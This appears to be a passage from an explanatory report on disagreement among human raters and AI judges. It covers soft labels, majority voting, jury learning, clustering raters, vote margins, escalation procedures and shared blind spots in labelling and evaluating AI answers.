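Perspectivists also differ over how long to keep the judgements separate. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) uses two terms from Cabitza and colleagues. Weak perspectivism means gathering several viewpoints but reducing them to one label, so a majority vote among deliberately varied raters would count. Strong perspectivism means keeping the viewpoints separate from data collection through to evaluation.

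The strong version needs a lot of data. Vitsakis and colleagues built a model with a separate output for each rater and compared it with an ordinary single-output model. The ordinary model predicted the split of votes better on all four of their datasets. In one dataset, a self-described moderate woman, a self-described liberal woman and a self-described conservative man judged Arabic tweets for misogyny. Their views seemed distinct enough to model, but the training set had only 657 tweets, while an earlier success with the same design had used tens of thousands of items. Another dataset had more than 800 raters, 91% of whom were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets.

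Vitsakis and colleagues still prefer separate outputs, because decision makers can use them to amplify minority views. But this works only for views that the model predicts well, and their results give little reason to expect good predictions on small datasets.

Keeping every view in a soft label is easier. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, did this for hate speech, abuse, irony and stance (the position an article takes on a controversy). Their models came closer to the raters' split on all four tasks but were not always more accurate. With one language model, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.3% on stance and fell from 79.1% to 74.4% on irony.

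Their largest gain was on hate speech, where replacing majority labels with soft labels raised a second language model's F1 score from 47.8 to 71.0. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model trained on majority labels had apparently learned nothing useful. A filter that called every post harmless would also have scored 47.8.

Xu and colleagues point out that courts offer a middle way. When judges disagree, the majority's ruling is binding and the court records the dissents. The filter would likewise follow one label for the fasting plan and keep Carla's objection on file for the next policy review.

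Unlike a filter for other people's comments, a system that writes its own answers can sometimes avoid the choice. Fleisig and colleagues note that one output may satisfy people who seem to want different things. For example, the system could put the warning before the fasting plan, which would meet Carla's objection and still give the user the information Dev thinks adults are entitled to.

### The case for equal votes

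Majority voting gives every rater on an item equal weight. The developer can also announce the rule before anyone sees an item, and anyone with the votes can check the result.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that, for a choice between two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), ignores who cast which vote, treats both options alike, and responds to added support, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. A developer who gives some raters extra weight because of their background gives up the second of these conditions.

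Perspectivists deliberately give some raters extra weight, so they have to say who deserves it. For the fasting plan, that could be people who have had eating disorders, people with diabetes, doctors, or healthy adults who resent being protected. Each group could claim special knowledge or a special stake, and each might produce a different label. A developer with a preferred answer could find a respectable reason to choose the panel that gives it, more easily than with a vote count.

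The developer still has influence, though, because someone has to recruit the raters. In one dataset that Vitsakis and colleagues used, six people rated tweets about Brexit, three of them Muslim immigrants and three not. If the two groups disagreed about a tweet, the vote would be tied, and whoever picked a seventh rater would decide the label. Fleisig and colleagues add that workers on Mechanical Turk, a large online labour market, have been younger and more often white than the US population. Counting these workers' votes equally therefore doesn't give equal weight to the people the filter will affect.

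Raters often have unequal influence across a dataset too. In the collection with more than 800 raters, some people judged a single tweet and one judged 1,988. Each had one vote per tweet, but the most active rater had far more influence on what a model would learn.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest choosing a point between "democratic" and "expert-driven" labelling for each task. A medical question needs raters with medical training, whereas the norms of an online community concern all its members. The case for majority vote is strongest for community norms, provided that the raters resemble the members.

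### Does majority voting silence minority groups?

A small group's effect on a majority vote depends on how the other raters vote. Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a group whose members all recognise a coded insult, and nobody else does. If panels of five are chosen at random, 59% will include no member of the group and fewer than 1% will include the three needed for a majority, so the label will almost always be "harmless".

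The same group does influence the result if the other raters are evenly divided. The share of all raters who call the comment harmful is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, and a majority of five calls it harmful 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the group were also evenly divided. Under majority voting, a small group therefore has the least influence when its members see something that no one else does, which is also when their knowledge matters most.

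In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues claim more broadly that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Their review includes no new measurements, so the claim rests on the papers they cite.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), one work they cite for the claim, used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). An average panel was 74% White. Gordon and colleagues compared a standard model trained on the combined ratings with their own model, which predicts each rater's score separately. The table shows how far each model's predictions were, on average, from individual raters' scores, in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

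| Raters | Standard model | Model of individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard model was clearly less accurate for Black raters than for the others. But it was as accurate for Hispanic raters as for White ones, slightly more accurate for Asian raters, and more accurate for women than for men. These results support a serious concern about accuracy for Black raters, but not the general claim about a White, male perspective.

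Even the result for Black raters has more than one possible explanation. A model that predicts near the middle of the scale will have larger errors for any group whose members use the ends more often, whether or not the combined label reflects their views. The published averages don't show whether the model's ratings were lower than Black raters' own, higher, or lower for some comments and higher for others.

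Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and others, which found that combined labels agreed most with white raters. Some of this agreement is expected when white raters cast most of the votes, but it is still a problem if the labels will affect people who were barely represented among the raters.

Data preparation can also exclude a group before anyone counts votes, and changing the voting rule would not correct this. Munir and colleagues cite an analysis in which 42% of experiments had excluded minorities at this stage by dropping categories with few people in them.

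### Does keeping every view keep prejudice too?

It does, unless the developer sets limits. Suppose a rater marks as toxic every comment that mentions a gay couple, and would do the same next month. Repeat ratings would show a stable view, and a model of that rater could learn it accurately.

Dropping raters who are far from the average is a poor remedy for prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a systematic distance from the value accepted as correct, from bias in the ordinary sense of prejudice. If most raters miss a slur that a member of the targeted group recognises, that member is the statistical outlier, and the average judgement may be the prejudiced one. Removing outliers would exclude this rater as well as one who objects to gay couples. Majority voting has a similar weakness, since it overrules a prejudice only when most raters don't share it.

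The developer therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the votes. The policy could state that a comment is never toxic merely because of who appears in it. The developer could show raters pairs of comments that differ only in whether the couple they mention is gay. A rater who repeatedly marks only one comment in a pair as toxic is breaking the policy, however many other raters do the same.

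Fleisig and colleagues observe that developers usually leave such limits unstated, which makes them hard to contest. Writing them down is itself a value judgement, and some raters will disagree with where the limits are set, but they can at least see what the limits are.

What the developer does with a prejudiced label also matters. Keeping it in a research dataset lets people measure how common the prejudice is, but using it to help decide which comments stay online does direct harm. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not automatically protect against this, because a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

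### How jury learning works

Jury learning keeps the raters separate until the last step and then produces a single verdict. It borrows from the systems that recommend films, which predict how a particular viewer would rate a particular film. In the version that Gordon and colleagues built for toxic comments, it works as follows:

1. **Predict each rater.** The model receives a new comment and estimates the score that every rater in the dataset would give it. It combines a language model's representation of the text with what it has learned about the rater and about the groups the rater belongs to.
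2. **Choose a composition.** The developer fills twelve seats by description, such as six women and six men, or three seats for Black jurors. The dataset has to contain the characteristics used.
3. **Draw the juries.** The system picks raters at random who fit the descriptions and averages their twelve predicted scores. It repeats this 100 times, usually with different people in the seats.
4. **Take the median.** The system sorts the 100 averages and takes the middle one. A comment with a median of at least 1, "slightly toxic", counts as toxic.

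With five juries instead of 100, the averages might be 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.30. The median is 0.95, so the comment passes, but two of the five juries would have called it toxic. The system reports this spread as well as the verdict.

The repeated draws stop a few unusual jurors, or a few bad predictions, from deciding the outcome. They don't help if the model's predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same direction.

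Film recommendations usually rely on other viewers' opinions of the same film. Here nobody has rated the new comment, so the model has to predict ratings from the comment's text and from how raters scored similar comments. Learning group patterns helps when a rater has left few ratings, while learning individual patterns allows predictions to differ between members of the same group.

The jury's composition can also change with the subject of the comment. In one of the paper's examples, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women for comments tagged #metoo, or to Black jurors for comments tagged #blm. The developer has to decide in advance which subjects call for which jurors, and what to do with a comment that concerns both subjects.

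### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the closest composition that would have reached the opposite verdict. If nine jurors come from a group with a predicted score of 0.6 and three from a group with a predicted score of 1.6, their average is (9 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.6) / 12 = 0.85, so the comment passes. Each seat that moves from the first group to the second raises the average by 1/12, or about 0.083.

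| Jurors at 0.6 | Jurors at 1.6 | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.85 | Not toxic |
| 8 | 4 | 0.93 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | 1.02 | Toxic |

Moving two seats reverses the verdict. To find such a change among many groups, the system minimises

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

where pₖ is the number of seats that group k has now and p*ₖ is the number it would have. The new seats must still add up to twelve, and the new average must be above 1. In the example, the sum is 2² + 2² = 8. If the dataset also had a third group with a predicted score of 2.5, giving it one seat from the first group would raise the average to 1.008 at a cost of only 1² + 1² = 2, so the system would choose that instead.

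The result also depends on averaging scores rather than counting votes. In the original jury, nine jurors are below the threshold and three are above it. Under a majority vote, seven of the twelve would have to be above it, so four seats would have to move. Averaging gives more influence to jurors with strong reactions, which may be what a developer wants for threats or slurs. But it also gives more influence to jurors who use the top of the scale freely.

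If changing two jurors would reverse a verdict, that verdict deserves a closer look. The search shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury, but not which of the two juries is fairer.

### What the 2022 tests found

Gordon and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 5,000 comments left out of its training data. Its average error for individual raters was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81. Group membership alone therefore accounted for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement, and adding the rater's identity accounted for the other 0.20.

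Some of that gain may reflect differences in raters' strictness rather than their viewpoints. A model can learn that Ana gives higher scores than Dev without learning which comments they would disagree on. An earlier study of the same ratings found that adjusting a standard model's predictions up or down for each rater made it far more accurate. Gordon and colleagues mention this result but don't report that simpler model in their comparison.

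For 550 comments with ten real ratings each, they compared the average of the ten raters' predicted scores with the average of their actual scores. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. If the errors for different raters were independent, averaging ten of them should have reduced the single-rater error of 0.61 to roughly 0.19. The gap between 0.19 and 0.27 suggests that the model tends to misjudge several raters on the same comment in the same direction, an error that repeated draws can't remove.

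They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to compose juries for an imaginary social network. They analysed the juries of 16, excluding two moderators who had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone", because the system applied it only to people who had described themselves that way. Most of the 16 said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Compared with the dataset's mix of raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors.

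On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's verdicts. Most of the reversals were on comments that people found hard to agree on. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46.4% of the time about these comments and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

Munir and colleagues attribute the figure, rounded to 14%, to changing who is on the jury, but the comparison also changed the model. The jury model was more accurate even when it predicted the judgements of the panels that had actually rated the comments, so it would probably have reversed some verdicts without any change of composition. Isolating the effect of the moderators' choices would require comparing their juries with a jury drawn from the dataset's usual mix, using the same model for both.

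A reversed verdict also isn't necessarily better. The moderators were few, half of them were under 25, and they were designing for a site that didn't exist. Their juries show that people asked to choose may depart from the default, and that doing so could affect a noticeable minority of decisions.

### Objections to predicted juries

The most obvious problem with jury learning is that one developer can set the jury's composition and try others until the verdicts look right, whereas in US courts opposing sides argue over the selection. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish their compositions, let outsiders try alternatives, and allow people to challenge the exclusion of a group. Choosing the composition before seeing any verdicts would also help. Even then, a company could blame the jury for unpopular decisions, although the company chose the jurors and the threshold.

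Small groups are another difficulty. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example, and most raters had judged about 20 comments each. The system rejects a jury composition if the dataset has too few people to fill the seats, but even enough people to fill them may be too few to represent their group. If ten raters from a group score a comment with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of about 0.32 as an estimate for the wider group. Drawing 100 juries from the same ten raters doesn't reduce that error, so the verdict can look much more settled than it is.

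The moderators' juries made this problem worse, since they gave non-binary people over 30 times their usual share of seats. On average, Gordon and colleagues had to leave out 4% of the requested seats because the dataset had too few matching people. When data on a group is thin, the model also relies on data from raters who seem similar, and may wrongly attribute their views to the group. The low errors in the table for Hispanic and Asian raters are reassuring, but an average over hundreds of people can hide failures for a smaller group within them.

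Finally, predicting a juror's answer doesn't let that person take part. The model might correctly predict that Dev would call the fasting plan safe, but it couldn't point to the policy's clause about warnings, and Dev would have no chance to read Carla's objection and change his mind. The prediction also reflects the view he held when he rated the training items. Munir and colleagues warn that labels become outdated as norms change, and a model of a person can too.

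Raters may also not have agreed to have their views used this way. To fill jury seats by sexual orientation or religion, a developer has to store these details with each rater's judgements, and an attacker might be able to link them to a name. A group that wants more say in moderation may get little from a system that simulates its members without consulting them. The case for predicted juries is stronger when the alternative is a standard model than when the developer could ask real people.

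### Grouping raters by background or by votes

Defining jury seats by race, gender or politics assumes that these characteristics help explain how people judge. Fleisig and colleagues report mixed evidence for this. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did little to predict disagreement. In another, race mattered, as did how much people used social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem. The errors of 0.81 and 0.61 in the jury study are consistent with this, since most of the predictable difference between raters did not come from differences between their groups.

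Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting: Agreement-Based Clustering to Model Annotator Perspectives*, group raters by how they vote. They compute each pair's agreement on the items both raters judged, usually with Cohen's kappa, and treat 1 minus that value as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm then groups raters who are close together. Each cluster gets one label per item, normally its majority vote, and a model learns to predict the clusters' labels. Besides the votes, the method needs only anonymous rater IDs, so it works on datasets with no information about raters' backgrounds.

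The researchers used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clustering raters makes a difference only where different items have different raters, which left 15 datasets for the main comparison. On nine of these, a set of models trained on clusters scored higher than both a model trained on majority labels and a set of models trained on individual raters. A cluster provides more training data than an individual rater, and some raters label far fewer items than others. In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one rater supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676.

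But the scores measured how well each method reproduced the majority label, not whether clustering represents minority views better, which was the reason for keeping the views apart. Some of the majority-trained models had also failed to learn, so beating them is weak evidence for clustering. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, for example, the baseline's F1 score of 26.5 is what a model would get by answering "neutral" every time.

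Clustering also changes how much each rater's vote counts. The eleven raters of the Nigerian Pidgin data fell into clusters of three, three and five, and each cluster had one vote in the final result. If all eleven judged the same text, two raters from each of the smaller clusters could decide the result, even if the other seven disagreed. A developer may want to protect small groups in this way, but that means choosing who gets more power, as does deciding who sits on a jury.

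| | Groups by background | Groups by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | What raters say about themselves | Rater numbers and enough shared items |
| What members have in common | A stated characteristic | Similar labels, for whatever reason |
| How the developer can describe a panel | "Six women and six men" | "Two clusters out of three" |
| Main weakness | Members often disagree with one another | A shared mistake looks like a shared view |

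Belay and colleagues did not compare their clusters with demographic groups, so it isn't known which predicts raters' judgements better. Demographic groups are more useful for deciding who sits on a panel, because a community can debate whether women should have more seats on a panel about harassment of women, which it couldn't do for a cluster that nobody can describe. Voting patterns are more useful for checking whether the people in those seats have anything in common beyond their demographic group.

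An algorithm would have put Ana, Ben and Carla in one cluster based on their original votes about fasting plans. But Ana and Ben had only misread the policy, while Carla had an objection of her own. A developer who treated the cluster as a shared viewpoint would have wrongly assumed that Ana and Ben agreed with Carla.

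## When does disagreement show that no single overseer should be trusted?

If the developer had asked only one overseer about the fasting plan, Carla would have blocked it and Dev would have allowed it, and the recorded label wouldn't show that the answer depended on who was on duty. Either of them may judge most other answers well, so their disagreement is evidence about this case rather than about them. If the split isn't due to a slip or a misread instruction, neither of them should settle this case alone.

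### What a vote margin is worth

Suppose raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and half of all answers are harmful. Each "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each "safe" vote divides them by the same number. Opposite votes cancel out, so only the vote margin m matters, which is the number of votes for the leading answer minus the number for the other:

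odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)ᵐ

| Vote | Margin | How often five raters split this way | Majority is right | "Harmful" majority is right if only 10% of answers are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 44% | 70% | 21% |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 39% | 93% | 59% |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 17% | 99% | 88% |

If each rater is right 70% of the time, a 3 to 2 majority is also right 70% of the time, because four of the votes cancel out and leave one. The same is true of a 51 to 50 vote. When harm is rare, a 3 to 2 vote for "harmful" is wrong about four times in five, because safe answers are so much more common that most of these votes are about them.

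A developer can also use the margin to decide when to stop adding raters. If raters judge an answer one after another until one side leads by three, the result is right 93% of the time and takes 6.4 raters on average. A panel of fixed size would need 11 to 13 raters to be as accurate.

Adding raters until one answer leads by three votes works only when splits come from chance errors. If people are evenly divided over values, one side will still reach that lead, after nine raters on average, but either side is equally likely to do so.

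### Why the choice of overseer matters

Suppose 60% of qualified raters would call an answer harmful. Two overseers working alone would disagree 48% of the time, and two panels of five would disagree 43% of the time, so using a panel hardly helps. If 90% would call it harmful, a panel helps much more, cutting the rate of disagreement from 18% to less than 2%.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from Thailand's bar exam, in which three human examiners gave the same essay answer 1, 7 and 8 points. It traces the gap to a question the regulations don't address. The average is 5.3, a score none of the examiners gave. A candidate's result on that answer would depend mainly on who marked it.

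Raters can also disagree most often on the cases where the decision matters most. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, had three eye specialists grade photographs from 335 people with diabetes. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild disease, only two had received the same grade from all three. The specialists agreed more often on the simpler question of whether to refer a patient, and they split 2 to 1 on 26 of the 335.

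### A procedure for split cases

Most disagreements have a simpler explanation than a real conflict of judgement, so it makes sense to check the cheaper explanations first:

1. Collect independent judgements. At least two people answer without seeing each other's verdicts.
2. Ask the same people again later, to find slips. For AI judges that compare two answers, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison twice with the order swapped. If the verdict flips, the developer records a tie or asks a human.
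3. Clarify the instruction and collect new ratings.
4. Have the raters discuss the case and then answer again in private.
5. If they still disagree, send the case to a panel, gather outside evidence or withhold a verdict.

Asking raters again can remove many disagreements. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If these were yes-or-no answers, and radiologists gave an answer contrary to their own view at the same rate on every case, only about 8% of pairs would hold opposite views of a case.

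The Polish eye study shows why the instructions come before discussion. For four patients, the three specialists and a screening program each gave a different grade, ranging from no disease to sight-threatening disease. Two had scars from earlier laser treatment, and the graders differed mainly over how to classify treated eyes. Adding one rule to the instructions would settle every such case. For the other two, Grzybowski and colleagues couldn't explain why anyone had graded eyes with several visible lesions as having no disease.

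The table gives invented figures for the time needed to judge 1,000 AI answers, assuming that one judgement takes a minute and each step settles some of the cases.

| Step | Cases | Time per case | Total hours | Other cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent judgements | 1,000 | 3 × 1 minute | 50 | Most go to cases with no dispute |
| Ask again | 200 | 3 × 1 minute | 10 | A delay, so that raters forget their first answers |
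| Clarify and rate again | 140 | 3 × 1 minute | 7 | Older labels may need review |
| Discuss | 50 | 3 × 10 minutes | 25 | A persuasive rater may win over people who were right |
| Panel of five | 20 | 5 × 20 minutes | 33 | The panel may split too |

The full procedure takes about 125 hours, compared with 17 for a single overseer. The last 20 cases take more than a quarter of that time, so the full procedure makes sense only where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

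The other two options for those 20 cases also have drawbacks. Getting outside evidence may be as easy as a quick web search or as invasive as a biopsy. Withholding a verdict keeps false certainty out of a dataset, but leaving disputed items out of a test makes the test easier. A live filter must either hold back the fasting plan until somebody reviews it, which gives Carla her way, or send it, which gives Dev his, so the developer has to choose a default in advance.

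### Why a lone arbiter doesn't solve the problem

Having one senior rater rule on the last 20 cases would be cheaper. Suppose the senior rater is also right 70% of the time, makes errors independently of the other raters, and rules on 3 to 2 splits. The senior rater sides with the majority in 58% of them, which makes the vote 4 to 2 and the ruling 84% likely to be right. In the other 42%, the senior rater sides with the minority, which ties the vote at 3 to 3 and leaves the ruling with a 50% chance of being right. Overall, the rulings are right 70% of the time, the same as if one overseer had decided every case from the start.

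An arbiter who is right 90% of the time would be worth having, and might, for example, have medical training that the raters lack. But seniority alone doesn't show that an arbiter is that accurate. The developer needs evidence from similar cases with known answers, and no such answers exist when the dispute is about values.

If five new raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time. The vote would also have a margin, so the developer could tell from a second 3 to 2 split that the case is still open. One person's ruling has no margin, so it looks equally certain whether all their colleagues would agree with it or half of them would object.

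### Predicting which cases will divide people

Having three raters judge every answer was the largest cost in the example. A developer could reduce it by predicting which answers raters will disagree about and collecting extra judgements only for those.

Raghu and colleagues did this for photographs of the back of the eye, most of which had grades from one to three doctors. One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen grades for an image differ:

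disagreement = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of doctors who gave grade k. A 3 to 2 split scores 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, and a unanimous grade scores 0.

The usual method trains a classifier to predict the share of doctors who will give each diagnosis, then computes disagreement from those shares. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict disagreement directly, which works better when doctors know things that the model doesn't. Suppose two patients' photographs look the same, but their medical histories show that one is ill and the other healthy. Doctors who know the histories agree on each patient. A classifier that sees only the photographs predicts a 50–50 split and so wrongly predicts disagreement, while a direct model can learn that doctors agree about such images.

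On real images, the direct model had a small advantage in finding the ones doctors disagreed about, with a ROC AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.766 for the better classifier.

Predicted disagreement also helped to find wrong grades. Each image in a separate set had individual grades from specialists, typically more than ten, and a consensus grade reached by three doctors in discussion. The best direct model scored 0.810 at identifying images whose majority grade differed from the consensus. It also ranked images by how far individual grades fell from the consensus about as accurately as a sample of five doctors' grades did, with a rank correlation of about 0.68, compared with 0.46 for a sample of two.

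This is good evidence that a model can help choose cases for a second opinion. But Raghu and colleagues didn't test whether the extra opinions improved anyone's diagnosis, and their answer key came from a discussion panel with the same weakness as the one Krause and colleagues used.

### Reasoning models and human disagreement

Language models could make similar predictions about text, but models trained to reason may be a poor choice. Developers train many of these with verifiable rewards, which a model receives when a program confirms its answer, such as a correct sum or code that passes a test.

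*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base, using five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between AI answers. On items where at least a third of raters had dissented, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the actual split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons.

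On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the split among raters in 62% of comparisons, but were better at predicting which items would divide people in only 40%.

Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 items where the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

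The 18% figure needs careful interpretation. On the contested items, the minority's share was always between a third and a half, so a model that predicted 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The reasoning models were off by 22 to 29 points on average, and the ordinary models by 19 to 29. Neither kind was good at recognising contested items, and the reasoning models were usually further off.

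Small models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted rater disagreement better than language models did on hate speech and emotions. But on preferences between AI answers, the small models' predictions barely correlated with how much raters disagreed, and the best language model's correlation was only 0.23. These language models date from around 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Asking a model what share of people would choose an answer also worked better than asking it for the likeliest answer ten times and counting the results, so a developer can't assume that repeated answers from one model will show how people would split.

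### AI judges that pass on difficult cases

AI judges can also refer cases when their confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap model that chooses the better of two answers. The method prompts it several times, each time with a few examples of human choices, and treats the results as votes from simulated raters. If the votes are too divided, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's votes are also too divided, the system gives no verdict.

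The researchers decide how much division is too much by comparing the judge's verdicts with human choices on a few hundred cases. They start with a strict threshold and relax it as long as they can be confident that the error rate is below a chosen limit. For 95% confidence in a limit of 5%, a judge with no errors needs at least 59 accepted cases, because a judge with a true error rate of 5% would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). A judge with one error needs at least 93.

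On comparisons from real chatbot users, GPT-4 matched the human choice about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. On summaries, with a target of 90%, it gave no verdict on 44% of cases.

Human raters disagreed somewhat more on the cases the system declined to judge. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it judged. The system's abstentions are therefore a useful but weak sign of human disagreement, and people would still receive many cases on which they largely agree.

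The guarantee is also limited to agreement with people and doesn't cover correctness. If most human raters have misread a policy, a judge can meet its target by repeating their mistake. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to choices among more than two answers.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that checks answers to factual questions. If its confidence is too low, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If its confidence is still too low, it can decline to judge. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using questions with known answers.

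With a 20% error limit, one judge could give a verdict without evidence on 7% of questions in a dataset of real web searches, and with evidence on 82%. A stricter limit removed most of this benefit. With a 5% limit, none of the judges could give a verdict on more than 2% of questions in the two hardest datasets. Evidence also made the judge less certain on 14 to 29% of questions.

The observed error rate stayed within the limit in all the tests. But another language model decided which answers matched the known ones, so its mistakes could have affected the measured error rates. Badshah and colleagues flagged the remaining cases for human review but didn't carry out that review.

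### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods depend on a rater or model disagreeing or being unsure. Raters who share a blind spot agree on the same wrong answer, so they don't flag it.

Suppose two raters are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no items. If they err independently, they disagree on 180 items and are both wrong on 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they disagree on 126 and are both wrong on 37. A developer who saw fewer disagreements might think the labels had improved, although the number of hidden errors had nearly quadrupled.

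AI judges often share errors, as Kohli's nine models did. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, answers that two AI judges disagreed on were often hard for humans to score too. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, which a check for disagreement would miss. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one AI judge made 84 errors with high confidence, and a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

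The eye specialists may have had the same problem. The screening program's referral decision differed from their majority's for 99 patients, and the specialists had been unanimous on 85 of them. A split was still a useful warning, since the program differed from the majority on 54% of split cases and 28% of unanimous ones. But reviewing only the split cases would have missed most of the differences. There was no independent diagnosis to show who was right, and the program may have referred too many patients, since it recommended referral in 79 of the 85 unanimous cases where it differed.

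Choosing overseers who agree with the group can make blind spots harder to find. In the Thai exam study, two of the three examiners read the disputed rules one way and the third read them differently. An AI judge that shared the third examiner's reading would agree less with the panel's average, so a developer who selected judges by agreement would reject it. The remaining judges would disagree less but wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

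### When unanimity is a warning

Agreement can become less convincing as more people agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with an invented Roman pot that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test gives the right answer 70% of the time. But 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made.

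If a few tests all point to Britain, the pot is most likely British. But after many such results, the additive becomes the more likely explanation, because an ordinary British pot would give 20 of them in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. At that point, the results give almost no evidence about where the pot was made.

The same calculation applies to raters who are right 70% of the time if misleading wording in 1% of items makes 90% of raters answer "harmful" whether or not the items are harmful.

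| Unanimous "harmful" votes | Probability of harm with no misleading items | Probability of harm if 1% of items mislead raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 62% |

Confidence peaks at five votes and then falls towards 50%, but not below it, so a suspicious unanimous vote is a reason to check the item, not to reverse the label.

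Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In the data they use, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt never reaches 95%, and it starts to fall once more than three witnesses agree unanimously. They also discuss an ancient Jewish rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge had found guilty. Their model supports the rule, although they acknowledge that judges who talk to one another don't vote independently.

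The effect occurs only when unanimity is surprising. In this example, if raters were right 95% of the time on ordinary items, long runs of agreement would be normal and confidence would keep rising. A developer should therefore be more suspicious when raters who usually disagree about a topic all agree.

### Checks that don't depend on disagreement

One way to find shared errors is to include items with known answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers by planting errors in the papers and recording each one, so an error can be identified even if every reviewer misses it. The AI judges that scored the reviews only had to check whether a review mentioned the recorded error, and their verdicts correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93. But this method can reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

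Judges can also check the original evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges from three tiers had balanced accuracies of 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, where guessing scores 0.5. Judges with the document scored at least 0.775, so changing the judge made little difference compared with supplying the document.

People with different training may notice what a panel has missed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 medical answers. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and comparing the judges only with one another could not have shown this. The researchers say other studies need to confirm how large the gap is and whether it appears elsewhere.

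Finally, a developer can audit a random sample of unanimous items. If an audit of 59 items finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among unanimous items is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 items without an error. These figures assume that the auditor would recognise an error, which is unlikely if the auditor has the same blind spot as the raters.
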